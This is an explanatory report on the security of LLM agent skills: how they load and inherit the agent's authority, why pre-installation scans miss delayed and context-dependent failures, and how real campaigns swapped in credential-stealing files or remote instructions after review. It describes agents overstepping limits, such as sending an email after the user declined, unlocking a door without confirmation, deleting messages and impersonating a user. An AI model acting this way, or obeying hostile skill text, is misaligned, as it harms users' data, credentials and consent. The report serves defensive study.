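# Runtime verification of LLM agent skills: detecting delayed and context-dependent failures

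## Agent skills and the checks made before installation

An agent skill is a directory of instructions, scripts and resources that a large language model (LLM) agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or building a web page. Anyone can publish a skill, and several skill marketplaces run automatic security checks and display the results. A passed check may not predict how the skill will behave later, because the check happens once, on one version of the files. The skill may then stay installed for months, on a machine and with requests that the check didn't cover.

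### From publication to effects

An LLM alone only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, such as ones that read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names an operation and its inputs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes this call as typically a JSON object. The surrounding program, which developers call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

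Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a block of labelled fields, the frontmatter, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text in any form. The skill's directory may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. A skill's bundle is the full set of files published in one version of the skill. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the standard when it came out, called it "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified".

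Anthropic's web-artifacts-builder skill is one example. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its opening. The description covers elaborate web pages with many components and excludes simple single-file ones. The instructions have five steps: run a bundled script to set up the project, edit the generated code, run a second bundled script to pack everything into one HTML file, show the result to the user, and optionally test it.

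Anthropic publishes this skill in a public GitHub repository, which is all that publishing a skill requires. The format has no central registry, so developers reuse skills by copying folders from one repository to another. Marketplaces also list skills. SkillsMP, an independent catalogue, said in an early FAQ that it scraped skills from public GitHub repositories with at least two stars, synced again when the repositories changed, and expected users to inspect the code themselves. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, lets authors publish to it directly.

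A user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the user approves nothing beyond the copy itself. The directory site skills.sh offers a single command that installs a skill for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and many other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill in the user's home folder is available in every project, and a skill committed to a shared repository is available to everyone who works in that repository.

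Loading then happens in three stages. At start-up the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece. When a request arrives, the model compares it with those descriptions and decides whether to load a skill. If the user asks for a budget dashboard with several linked pages, the agent will probably pick web-artifacts-builder and read its full instructions into the conversation. It opens or runs the other files only when a step needs them, so the set-up script runs at step one and the packing script at step three. The scripts and the agent's own commands then produce the skill's effects, which include new files on the user's disk.

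None of this is certain to happen. Destefanis and colleagues stress that the model selects skills probabilistically and that no compiler or type checker verifies the choice. A vague description may keep a skill from loading, and the agent may carry out unclear instructions wrongly without any error message. *Skill Roulette* (2026) similarly notes that a skill's procedure has an effect only if the agent invokes the skill and then follows it. The same bundle can therefore go unused in one session and run a dozen commands in the next.

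How a skill runs depends partly on the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, once Claude Code loads a skill's instructions, they stay in the conversation for later turns. A skill's text can also contain shell commands, which Claude Code runs and replaces with their output before the model reads the text. Claude Code checks these commands against the user's permission rules but never asks the user to approve them. If a skill was synced from a claude.ai account, Claude Code does not run its commands on the user's machine.

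### Inherited authority

Installing a skill gives the session no new privileges, but it gives the skill what Pandey and colleagues call "the standing to direct the agent", without a confirmation for each action. The operating system limits what the agent's process can access, and the harness limits which tools the model may call and on what terms. Within those limits, the skill's instructions can direct the agent's use of everything the session already has: the user's files, a shell (the command line), stored credentials such as passwords and access keys, and the network. An agent following a hostile skill is an example of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own legitimate authority at someone else's prompting.

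Harm of this kind does not require any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet-summarising skill whose last instruction tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The agent could already read the file and reach the network, so the skill only needed an instruction that combined the two.

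Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 marketplace listings and found evidence of shell use in half of them. They also found evidence of reading files in 35%, writing files in 31%, sending data over the network in 31%, and access to credentials in 13%. Seven in ten listings had at least one of these capabilities, and 397 combined credential access with network access, which could allow a skill to steal credentials. The study inferred these capabilities from the skill bundles rather than observing the skills in use, and it rated only 5.4% of the skills malicious or suspicious. Metano Labs, the company behind the study, built the scanner that produced these figures, and no third party evaluated it. Still, the broad pattern is hard to doubt, since useful skills tend to need such capabilities.

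What a skill can do also depends on where it runs. Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party* that the same skill text can have different capabilities on different hosts, because the host decides which tools are visible and where they may run. A reviewer who has the complete bundle still lacks this information about the host.

### The allowed-tools field

The optional frontmatter field allowed-tools lists tools that the standard defines as "pre-approved to run". An entry can name a tool, such as "Read", or a set of commands, such as "Bash(git:*)" for any shell command that begins with git. In Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user first. The field resembles a phone app's permission list, but it does not limit what the skill may do, because every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings.

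Anthropic's documentation warns that a skill can use the allowed-tools field to grant itself broad tool access, and that Claude Code applies the field even during non-interactive runs in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. The grant lapses when the user sends the next message. To restrict an agent, the user or the organisation has to write deny rules in the permission settings, which apply across all skills. Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field, which removes tools for a turn, but the common standard does not include it. Support for allowed-tools varies because the standard marks it as experimental. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its software development kit stated that the field had no effect on skills loaded through the kit.

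Few authors use it. Pandey and colleagues could parse the frontmatter of 6,061 listings, and only 770 of those, about one in eight, declared anything. The opening of web-artifacts-builder has no such line either, although its instructions run two shell scripts. Of the 770 listings with a declaration, 59% understated what the bundle could do, 39% overstated it, and 22% matched. These percentages add up to more than 100 because 157 listings left out one kind of access and claimed another they did not need.

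An understated list gives a reviewer too narrow a picture of the skill, but the agent will still ask before using the omitted tools. An overstated list removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found mostly over-requesting. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, because a developer who forgot to request a permission on those platforms ended up with a broken app, whereas a skill still works if its author forgets to list a tool. The field also cannot declare access to credentials or to environment variables, where programs often keep their keys, and no marketplace or agent checks the list against the bundle. A check before installation therefore has to examine the files themselves.

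### The number of skills

There are far too many skill files for people to read. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 SkillsMP indexed over 4 million SKILL.md files, SkillNet held more than 500,000 skills and ClawHub held more than 85,000. The count on skills.sh had passed a million by August. These totals overlap and include many duplicates. Destefanis and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files. About half were exact copies of another file in the collection, leaving some 1.9 million distinct texts.

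Growth has been quick but uneven. One marketplace went from 15,082 skills in a December 2025 crawl to 73,193 in a crawl a month later. ClawHub had 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June. Growth then slowed, and Xiong and Zhang found 68,096 listings in mid-July, so the November figure implies steady growth since July rather than a second surge. Manual review already could not keep up in early February, when daily uploads first reached the hundreds, according to Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by the security company Snyk.

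### Pattern scanners, LLM judges and sandbox runs

A pattern scanner searches a bundle for text or code that matches a fixed list of rules. ClawHub's own engine works this way, with rules for such things as signs of credential theft and prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). Each match has a severity, and the engine uses the matches to label the bundle clean, suspicious or malicious. Other scanners add rules for combinations, such as code that reads a secret and also contacts the network. Rule-based scanning is fast and gives the same result every time. Three of the four rule-based scanners that Yang and colleagues timed needed four seconds or less per skill. But rules match text very literally. One scanner reported undeclared shell access in a skill that had declared it, because the rule recognised the tool's name only when it stood alone.

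An LLM judge reads the bundle and gives a reasoned opinion. The simplest form, used in Cisco's skill-scanner, puts the skill's contents into one prompt and has a model list security findings, each with a category, a severity and an explanation. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that works in stages. It gathers context, compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with what the code does, and then reviews its own findings to discard the weak ones. A judge can assess whether reading a password makes sense for a particular skill, which a rule cannot. But its answer depends on the model used, and it takes more compute than rules do, from about 8,000 to over 300,000 tokens per skill in Yang and colleagues' tests. Many products use both methods. Snyk's scanner, for instance, combines several LLM judges with fixed rules. Both methods are static inspection, meaning that they judge a skill by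 reading its files without running it.

In a sandbox run, an agent loads the skill in an isolated test environment and uses it for a task while the environment records what happens. Pandey and colleagues logged the processes, tool calls and outgoing network traffic, then passed this trace to a judge model that had not reviewed the files. Unlike a file review, the trace provides evidence of what the skill and agent did. But a single run exercises only some of a bundle's instructions and code, on one machine and for one request.

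All the marketplace scanners whose code Yang and colleagues could study check a skill by reading it, without running it. ClawHub runs three of them: its own engine, NVIDIA's skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub also added VirusTotal, which pools the results of many malware scanners, after the malicious campaigns of early 2026. skills.sh shows audits from Snyk, Socket and Gen Digital, which run as closed remote services. Accounts of SkillsMP conflict, as Yang and colleagues list it as having no scanner, while Pandey and colleagues cite its documentation as describing an automated scan at installation. A "passed" label can therefore reflect quite different amounts of scrutiny. The labels also often contradict each other, and the three scanners that Xiong and Zhang compared on ClawHub disagreed about 23,702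 of 61,990 listings.

Some publishers also sign their skills cryptographically. Metere warns that signing does not replace a check, because a signature shows only that someone once endorsed the files, not that the skill behaves as claimed.

### Measuring a detector

On ClawHub, skillspector recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analysed, so the error rate of its warnings matters as much as their number. Three measures describe how far to trust such a detector. Suppose a detector examines 100 skills, 10 harmful and 90 harmless, and flags 9 of each.

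- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 9 of 18, or 50%.

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful skills are. If the same detector examines 1,000 skills of which only 10 are harmful, it will flag 9 of those and 99 harmless ones, so precision falls to about 8%. Published precision figures are therefore hard to apply to a marketplace. Yang and colleagues tested on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, whereas Pandey and colleagues' scanner rated about one listing in twenty malicious or suspicious.

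Recall covers only the kinds of harm that researchers recognised when they labelled the test skills as harmful or harmless. If a skill does damage only under a condition that nobody noticed, they label it harmless, and a detector that passes it is marked correct.

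## Delayed activation and context-dependent failure defined

Delayed activation is harm that begins only after a skill has been reviewed, and context-dependent failure is harm that occurs only in certain circumstances. A check before installation can miss either one, and neither requires an attacker.

### Seven inputs

One can write behaviour as a function whose output is a trace, the ordered record of the actions taken in one run:

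trace = f(bundle, request, environment, model, state, remote content, time)

| Input | What it covers | Typical value in a sandbox run |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | All files of the published version | That version |
| User request | The task and the user's later replies | A few test tasks |
| Local environment | Files, credentials, settings, the harness, other installed skills | One prepared test machine |
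| Agent model | The LLM that reads the instructions | One model |
| Stored state | Memories, counters and files left by earlier runs | Empty |
| Remote content | Web pages, packages and online services | Whatever the servers return that day |
| Time | The date, and the time since installation | The day of the check |

Static inspection covers only the first of these inputs. A sandbox run supplies all seven, but only one value of each.

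The harness alone can make a large difference. *SkVM* (2026), a study of how skills carry over between models and agents, describes a scheduling task on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 with a skill in one harness and 0 with the same skill in another. A missing dependency had a milder effect. Claude Opus 4.6 still completed every run, but it produced 56–69% more output because it had to diagnose the problem and install the package itself. A reviewer whose machine already had the package would not see this installation in the trace.

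A language model's output is also partly random, so the same seven values can produce different traces. The definitions are therefore easier to state using h, the probability that a run with given inputs includes a harmful action. A skill is safe for its users if h is close to zero for all the inputs they will supply. A check before installation estimates h for a handful of those inputs.

### The two definitions

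Delayed activation is harmful behaviour that begins only after review, because of elapsed time, repeated use, stored state or changed content. The function h is near zero on the day of the check and rises later, even if the request, the environment and the model stay the same. For example, *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, describes skills with a helper script that rewrites the agent's prompt, which changes how the agent interprets its tasks. A sandbox run that ended after one task would record the edit but might miss its consequences.

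Context-dependent failure is harm, intended or not, that occurs only with certain requests, files, settings, models or other skills. For these failures, h differs between users on the same day.

Two tests are enough to classify most cases. Activation is delayed if running the skill with the affected user's exact request, machine and model would have caused no harm on the day of the review. The failure is context-dependent if someone with a different request, machine or model would have avoided the harm on the day it occurred.

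Some failures are both delayed and context-dependent. For example, a skill that starts copying cloud credentials on a certain date harms only people who have such credentials, and only from that date. A failure is delayed but not context-dependent when a skill starts deleting files on a certain date for every user and task. It is context-dependent but not delayed when a skill mishandles one file format from the first day, even if a particular user doesn't open such a file until months later.

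The difference affects the choice of remedy. Broader testing before installation could in principle find a failure that is only context-dependent, because the conditions that trigger it already exist. The same testing may miss delayed activation, which may depend on a web page that nobody has written yet.

Neither definition mentions intent. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test suite for agents, similarly separates the source of a risk from the harm it causes. The sources it lists include poisoned skills, contaminated memory and "intrinsic failures", which need no attacker.

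Most known malicious skills don't seem to use elaborate triggers. Of the 703 that *MalSkillBench* collected from ClawHub, 607 presented a harmless-looking task and required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. But skills that delay their malicious behavior are harder to find, so the collection probably understates how common they are.

### The file organiser

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives an example that depends on the user's files. A skill offers to organise a folder, but one of its resource files contains a rule that selects files ending in .json, a common format for data and settings, and sends them for review. A pattern scanner can miss this rule if the rule contains none of the usual suspicious terms, and an LLM judge may mistake it for ordinary file management.

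Now keep the bundle, the request and the model fixed, and change only the folder.

- In an empty folder, the rule matches nothing. The trace contains a directory listing and no transfer.
- In a folder with a .json file of public weather data, the agent sends that file out. The user may not have wanted this, but it does little damage.
- In a folder with auth.json, a common name for a file of login credentials, the agent takes the same steps and exposes the credentials.

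The last two traces contain the same kinds of action and differ only in the contents of the files. The condition written in the skill is a file extension, but harm occurs only if a matching file holds a secret. A reviewer can find the extension condition in the bundle but can't tell from it whether the user's disk has such a file.

Suppose the user signs up for a new service three weeks after installing the skill, and auth.json appears only then. The harm starts late, but this is a context-dependent failure, not delayed activation, because a reviewer with the same folder would have seen the failure on the first day. The rule need not be malicious, since an author who wanted a second opinion on configuration files could have written it without thinking about credentials.

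### Safety rules that fail on ordinary requests

Many skills include safety rules, such as an instruction to ask before deleting anything. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow these rules when the user is honest, the agent is working correctly and no one has planted instructions.

The team translated each rule into a forbidden path through the trace, with a source, a sink and a gate. For the rule "Deletes require user confirmation", the source is the user's request, the sink is the delete operation and the gate is the confirmation. A run violates the rule if a chain of linked events leads from the source to the sink without passing through the gate. An LLM extracts the structure of the rule and labels the events in the trace, and an ordinary graph search then determines whether the run violates the rule.

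The team searched for violations by fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. An LLM rewrote plausible user messages using 16 kinds of change, such as replacing "delete" with "take care of", adding urgency, or answering a request for confirmation with a vague yes. The system favoured the kinds of change that had come closest to causing a violation so far. Each input ran three times in a full OpenClaw installation that contained only the skill under test and simulated any operation with side effects. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each skill was tested for at most 50 rounds.

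The agent broke at least one rule in 120 of 402 skills, or 29.9%. This rate applies only to a filtered set. The team began with 13,433 skills and kept only those that stated explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and had executable code. The 120 skills are 0.9% of the original collection, but the team did not test the skills it filtered out. The system was also searching for failures, and it merged the three traces for each input, so one bad run could be enough to count as a failure. Some messages are questionable examples of ordinary use, such as one in which the user shouts about a fire alarm while ordering a deletion. In about three of ten such skills, some plausible conversation led the agent to break a rule, but the test did not measure how often a typical user would encounter the problem.

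Still, the individual cases are convincing. In 26 skills already in use, the team found previously unknown violations that mattered for security, and the maintainers or the platform had confirmed three by the time of submission. One smart-home skill requires confirmation before the agent locks or unlocks anything, but when asked to "Unlock the front door," the agent did so immediately. The confirmation prompt needed someone at a keyboard to answer it, and the script treated a missing answer as consent. The skill also had a more general command that operated the lock without any check, and the agent used that one. An author who tried the protected command in a terminal would have seen the prompt and concluded that the check worked.

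In another case, the failure depended on the conversation. An agent with a Google Workspace skill showed the user a summary of an email and asked for approval. The user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content." The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text. The skill required a "yes" but didn't specify what counted as one or what the agent should do after a refusal.

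A closer reading of the rules would not have caught all of these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills, a separate LLM judge had rated every rule as well written. Li, Wen and colleagues trace most violations to six recurring defects:

- The rule assumes a person at a keyboard.
- It covers some dangerous operations but not others.
- It uses undefined words such as "confirm" or "critical".
- It refers to files or tools that don't exist.
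- It appears only after the steps it should restrict.
- It contradicts another rule.

A security-audit skill had the fourth defect. It called for a script that was missing from the bundle, so the agent wrote a 6 KB replacement and ran it without review.

### Faults that appear later

Delayed faults can also occur without an attacker. An author writes a skill for a particular version of a website or program, and the skill can break when that website or program later changes, even though the bundle stays the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break a skill this way, including moved web addresses, new software versions, changed login methods and retired functions.

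*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested this by changing websites after agents had learned working skills for them. After one layout change, the agent ran its old reporting step without finding the page that had moved, and returned an outdated figure. In another test, a pop-up blocked the page, and the agent got stuck in a ten-step loop without producing an answer. The loop is easy to notice, but a user could act on the outdated figure without suspecting an error.

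An agent's own checks may miss these failures because they run in the same environment as the work. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes 13 of its confirmed failures (10.4%) to a mismatch between the environment a skill led to and the one in which the result had to work. In eight of these, the skill indirectly led the agent to change its own set-up, for instance by installing something locally, so the agent tested its work under conditions that the evaluator's machine did not share.

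### Harmful actions under ordinary settings

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) left the skill unchanged and varied the agent's configuration. An OpenClaw agent reads several text files that describe its personality, its user, its memories and its recurring tasks. In the function, these files belong to the local environment and the stored state. Its search could also change the user's request.

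The team took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and had a model, Gemma4-31b, propose two to five harmful actions for each, such as raising a speaker to an unsafe volume. They kept 1,590 actions above a minimum severity. Each search started from the files of a fresh installation, and an LLM made five changes per round for up to 25 rounds. It was told to keep the changes realistic and not to request the harmful action or hide commands in the files. The agent then ran with simulated tools, and a judge model decided whether it had carried out the action and how unsafe the run was. The search ended at the first success.

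The adversarial search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one success. Most of these popular skills therefore have some configuration under which the agent takes a malicious action, if "malicious" describes the action and not anyone's intent. Because the search tries as many as 125 configurations, a skill has many chances to fail, and the result does not measure how often failures occur. Pandey and colleagues make this point about the study, distinguishing exposure under an adversarial search from exposure at default installation.

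A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations benign, which seems generous in places. Before the agent mass-deleted Slack messages, the search had added a "Digital Hygiene" principle that treated unprompted deletion as a core competency and discouraged the agent from asking first. A real user might write that, but it comes close to requesting the deletion. The weather skill is a better example of an ordinary configuration causing a failure, since a recurring task to look for signs of extreme weather was enough to make the agent issue invented warnings.

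Of the successful configurations, 68.7% changed the file that contains recurring tasks, and the agent tended not to contact the user for confirmation while working through those tasks. A sandbox run in which a tester types a request and waits for the answer would miss this situation.

The main experiment used a single open model, but four others gave similar results on a subset of 25 skills, where the search succeeded on 72% to 92%. On a subset of 100 skills, the search found a harmful configuration for 80%, while VirusTotal flagged 15% and ClawHub's LLM-based scan flagged 38%. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that those scanners address a different problem, detecting malicious content in the files. The gap is therefore little indication of the scanners' quality, but it does mean that a clean scan is weak evidence of how a skill will behave under a user's own settings.

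### Triggers and ordinary conditions

A trigger is the condition that must hold before a given behaviour occurs. The term does not imply harm, and almost every useful program contains triggers. *ReSkill* (2026), a method for training agents with skills, uses "trigger" for the rule that determines when to load a skill, for example just after the agent has run a search.

Whether a condition is dangerous depends on the behaviour it triggers and whether the skill's stated purpose explains it. A tax skill that switches to new rates on 1 January and a file-tidying skill that begins deleting files on that date could contain the same date comparison, so the comparison alone doesn't reveal which skill is dangerous. The tax skill needs the condition because tax rates change on fixed dates, but nothing about tidying files explains a change in behaviour on 1 January.

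The same test handles legitimate skills that act only on certain machines. For example, a laboratory skill might erase a test phone only if its serial number is on an approved list. A sandbox without an approved phone would record no erasure, just as it would record no harm from a malicious skill that waits for a particular target. But erasing an approved phone is not a failure, because the user asked for it, and removing the condition would make the skill more dangerous. If someone adds a personal phone to the list by mistake and the skill erases it, that is a context-dependent failure.

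The agent can also misapply a condition that is correct. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents often apply plausible guidance mechanically, miss a condition in it, or carry over assumptions that no longer hold. Even if a reviewer confirms that the laboratory skill includes the serial-number check, the agent may not perform it.

A trigger may not appear in the bundle. The smart-home skill's trigger was the absence of a keyboard, which the author had presumably never considered. Searching a bundle for suspicious conditions can therefore find only the triggers that someone wrote into it.

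### Refusals, random errors and combinations

Models differ in what they refuse, so the same harmful instruction can be dangerous with one and harmless with another. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, asked Claude models to download and run a script with pairs of real skills loaded. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Since only the model changed, the failure looks context-dependent.

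A control experiment complicates that reading. Six models from other companies complied most often when no skills were loaded, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 with the suspect pair. The harmful step came from the user's request, and the skills did not encourage it. The definition should therefore count a failure against a skill only if h is higher with the skill than in the same run without it.

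If the harmful instruction is in the bundle itself, Lan and Xiao label the skill malicious even when the agent refuses to follow it, and they record the refusal separately. That seems right, because the next user may have a more compliant model.

An error that occurs at random is neither delayed nor context-dependent, because h is the same for every user on every day. In practice, random errors are harder to classify. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, 268 of 876 combinations of model and task produced both successes and failures over three runs of the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found across 8,000 runs that all four models it tested varied their actions on identical inputs.

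With only a few runs, however, random failure can look like delayed activation or context-dependent failure. Suppose a skill fails at random in one run out of three on every machine. Three runs on a second machine will all succeed with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, so a tester could wrongly conclude that something on the first machine triggered the failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that such variation makes failures intermittent and hard to trace. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore measures consistency on identical inputs separately from robustness to changed wording. Some of the rule violations that Li, Wen and colleagues found may also be due more to chance than to the wording of the request. In *CONTRA*, too, the agent impersonated a user on Slack in the second round of the search, with no change to its configuration files.

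When two skills are unsafe only in combination, the failure is context-dependent because each skill is part of the other's environment. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 cases in which one skill could only find things and the other could act on them, for example by changing access permissions. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the exact target it had found with the first. The first skill alone never caused harm, and the second alone caused harm in 1.4% of trials. With both skills and a neutrally worded request, 33.6% of trials were harmful.

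Xie and colleagues express the risk of such a path as a × q, where a is the probability that the agent goes from one skill to the other and q is the probability that harm results if it does. Both depend on the model. With the two skills together, the rate of harmful outcomes ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. In a second test, however, Opus 4.5 installed a harmful skill in all 401 trials where a review skill had endorsed it, and in none without the endorsement.

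Such a failure comes from the combination of installed skills, since neither bundle is defective alone. It is also hard to tell how many combinations are dangerous. Wang and colleagues formed 211,575 pairs from 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed the team's capability rules, and their scanner flagged 22% of the pairs. After auditing 200 individual warnings by hand, they estimated that only 18% of all warnings pointed to a real risk.

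Some combinations of skills cause harm only with a third input. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, identified 612 risky chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean. In one chain, an agent uses the first skill to read public issues on the code-hosting site GitLab, and text in an issue leads it to install and run a project using the second. The harm requires both skills and an outsider who has posted such text. If the outsider posts it after the user has installed the skills, the failure is both context-dependent and delayed.

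## Skills whose content changes after review

Some of what an agent reads or runs when it uses a skill may have changed since the review. Security researchers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. That gap lasts a fraction of a second, but for an agent skill it can last as long as the skill stays installed.

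*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this pattern "checked once, trusted forever". It gives skill packages as an example, because their signatures are checked at installation and every later use relies on that result. The standard defence is to check again as close as possible to the moment of use, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) does for agents that operate web browsers. The second check has to cover everything that could have changed, including what the skill uses outside its own files.

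### Four sources of change

The simplest change is a version update, where the reviewer approved version 1.0 but the agent later loads version 1.1. Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, tested a prominent skill marketplace and found that it scanned a skill when first listing it and again only once the skill became popular. Between scans, the site kept displaying the original result even if the files had changed. The marketplace's update command updated all installed skills together without showing what had changed, and users could not pin individual skills to a version.

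A skill can also change through its dependencies, the separate packages that its scripts need. Unless the skill pins a dependency to an exact version, the installer typically fetches the newest one, so the agent may run package code that did not exist at the time of review. SafeDep, which makes a scanning tool, describes such code in its *Agent Skills Threat Model* as "determined at runtime, not at review time", and adds that all open-source software has this problem. Some tools fetch dependencies afresh for each run, so new code can arrive without anyone updating the skill.

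When a skill fetches instructions from a remote address, the reviewer approves a link whose contents can later change. The agent reads whatever the page contains when the skill runs and may follow it as part of the skill. Online services can also change after review. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls against approved descriptions, would pass a tool described as read-only even if its operator had since made it write records.

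Finally, a skill can alter its own files on the user's machine, so a later session loads a version that the reviewer did not approve. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 192 test cases in which a skill appears harmless in one session but changes its own files, and the harm follows when another session reuses it. Across eight combinations of model and harness, the rate of harm ranged from 9.4% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to 69.3% with GPT-5.4 in Codex.

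The low figure for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that the model resists the attack, because it explicitly refused in only 14.1% of cases and in most of the others never used the file that carried the attack. When it did use the file, harm followed 41.5% of the time. Splitting the attack across two sessions also made refusals rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 25.3% of single-session cases but only 2.1% of two-session cases. Ning and colleagues suggest that the delay makes the malicious purpose harder to see. Their two-session cases come from only 12 pairs of tasks and use a single method of changing the files, and the study does not measure how common such skills are in marketplaces.

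### AIR's test skill

The security company AIR tested the remote-instruction route on real users, and its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published the results on 22 June 2026 (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). Their skill offered to build a landing page for a brand and referred the agent to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions to download and run a script.

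The Hacker News (2026) reports that the script only sent the user's email address to AIR. The company used these messages to count the agents reached, which it put at roughly 26,000, including some on corporate accounts. Every scanner AIR tried had rated the skill safe.

No one outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 figure. AIR has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that vets skills and other agent add-ons, and runs a marketplace of add-ons it has approved. The same caution applies to its broader count, reported by SiliconANGLE, of more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources.

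The Hacker News notes that other researchers had already demonstrated the weakness, so the evidence for it does not depend on those figures. It also notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside content because the content can change after vetting. Hoppe found the skill file still publicly available in a GitHub repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

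### The cloned skills on skills.sh

A criminal campaign in July 2026 used new versions instead. An attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, together with its skills, and published the copy under a similar name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from archived pages and the repository's history.

- On 5 July, the copied skills first appeared on skills.sh with install counts. Their files still matched the originals.
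- On 11 July, the attacker altered the skill files so that agents would download and run a program that stole credentials.
- On 1 August, Zenity Labs noticed the skills, which were still on the site's list of trending skills.
- By 2 August, Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub had removed them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a number of people, since the site counts every install and the total combines several related skills. Such counts are easy to inflate, as Orca Security found on the marketplace it tested. The number of victims is unknown, although Zenity recorded the program collecting credentials in its own test runs. Zenity sells security products for AI agents and made the discovery while preparing a conference talk, but its report lists file fingerprints, server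 addresses and dates that others can check.

Most of those installs probably came after the skills became malicious. On 11 July the site's 24-hour list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. If the preceding days had no more installs than that, the family had fewer than 300,000 installs before the change and about 1.4 million after it. Anyone who installed a skill after the change received harmful files from a listing that had gained its early popularity while the files were clean. A new check at installation would at least have examined the harmful files.

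The same attacker also published two Python packages that stole credentials. Security researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the altered skills stayed on the site for 22 days. After the skills were removed, people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

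### How many skills are exposed

Of the 6,309 marketplace listings that Pandey and colleagues examined, 2,871 declared a dependency, and 2,830 of those (99%) had at least one that was unpinned, meaning it had no fixed version. In 75 listings, a dependency relied on a host that an outsider could take over, which would let them control what it serves. An unpinned dependency makes harm possible but isn't evidence of it, and many new package releases fix security flaws. In the same study, a model labelled 180 listings as self-modifying, so that count is only indicative.

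In *From Registry to Repository* (2026), Gao, Baltes and colleagues followed 16,244 software-engineering skills in public GitHub projects over the year to May 2026 and found that 58.8% changed at least once after they were created. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) similarly found that 64.3% of skills had at least two commits (saved sets of changes). But 58.5% had fewer than five rounds of changes, only 4% had more than 20, and the changes tended to come in short bursts.

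A one-time approval will go out of date for most skills, but they usually change only a few times, so a company with a few dozen installed skills could plausibly have someone read every revision. That person would need to read the instructions as well as the code, because *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that revisions mostly concern a skill's rules or procedures and that the executable parts of most skills don't change.

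### What each remedy catches

Suppose a reviewer approves version 1.0 of a report-writing skill on 1 March. The skill has a link to a page of formatting instructions, a notes file that the agent may edit, and a script that uses an unpinned charting package. The reviewer overlooked a condition in the skill that makes the agent start deleting old reports on 1 May. The table shows what four remedies would do if each covered only the skill's own files.

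| Date | Event | Version pinning | Hash check before each run | Read-only installation | Rescanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
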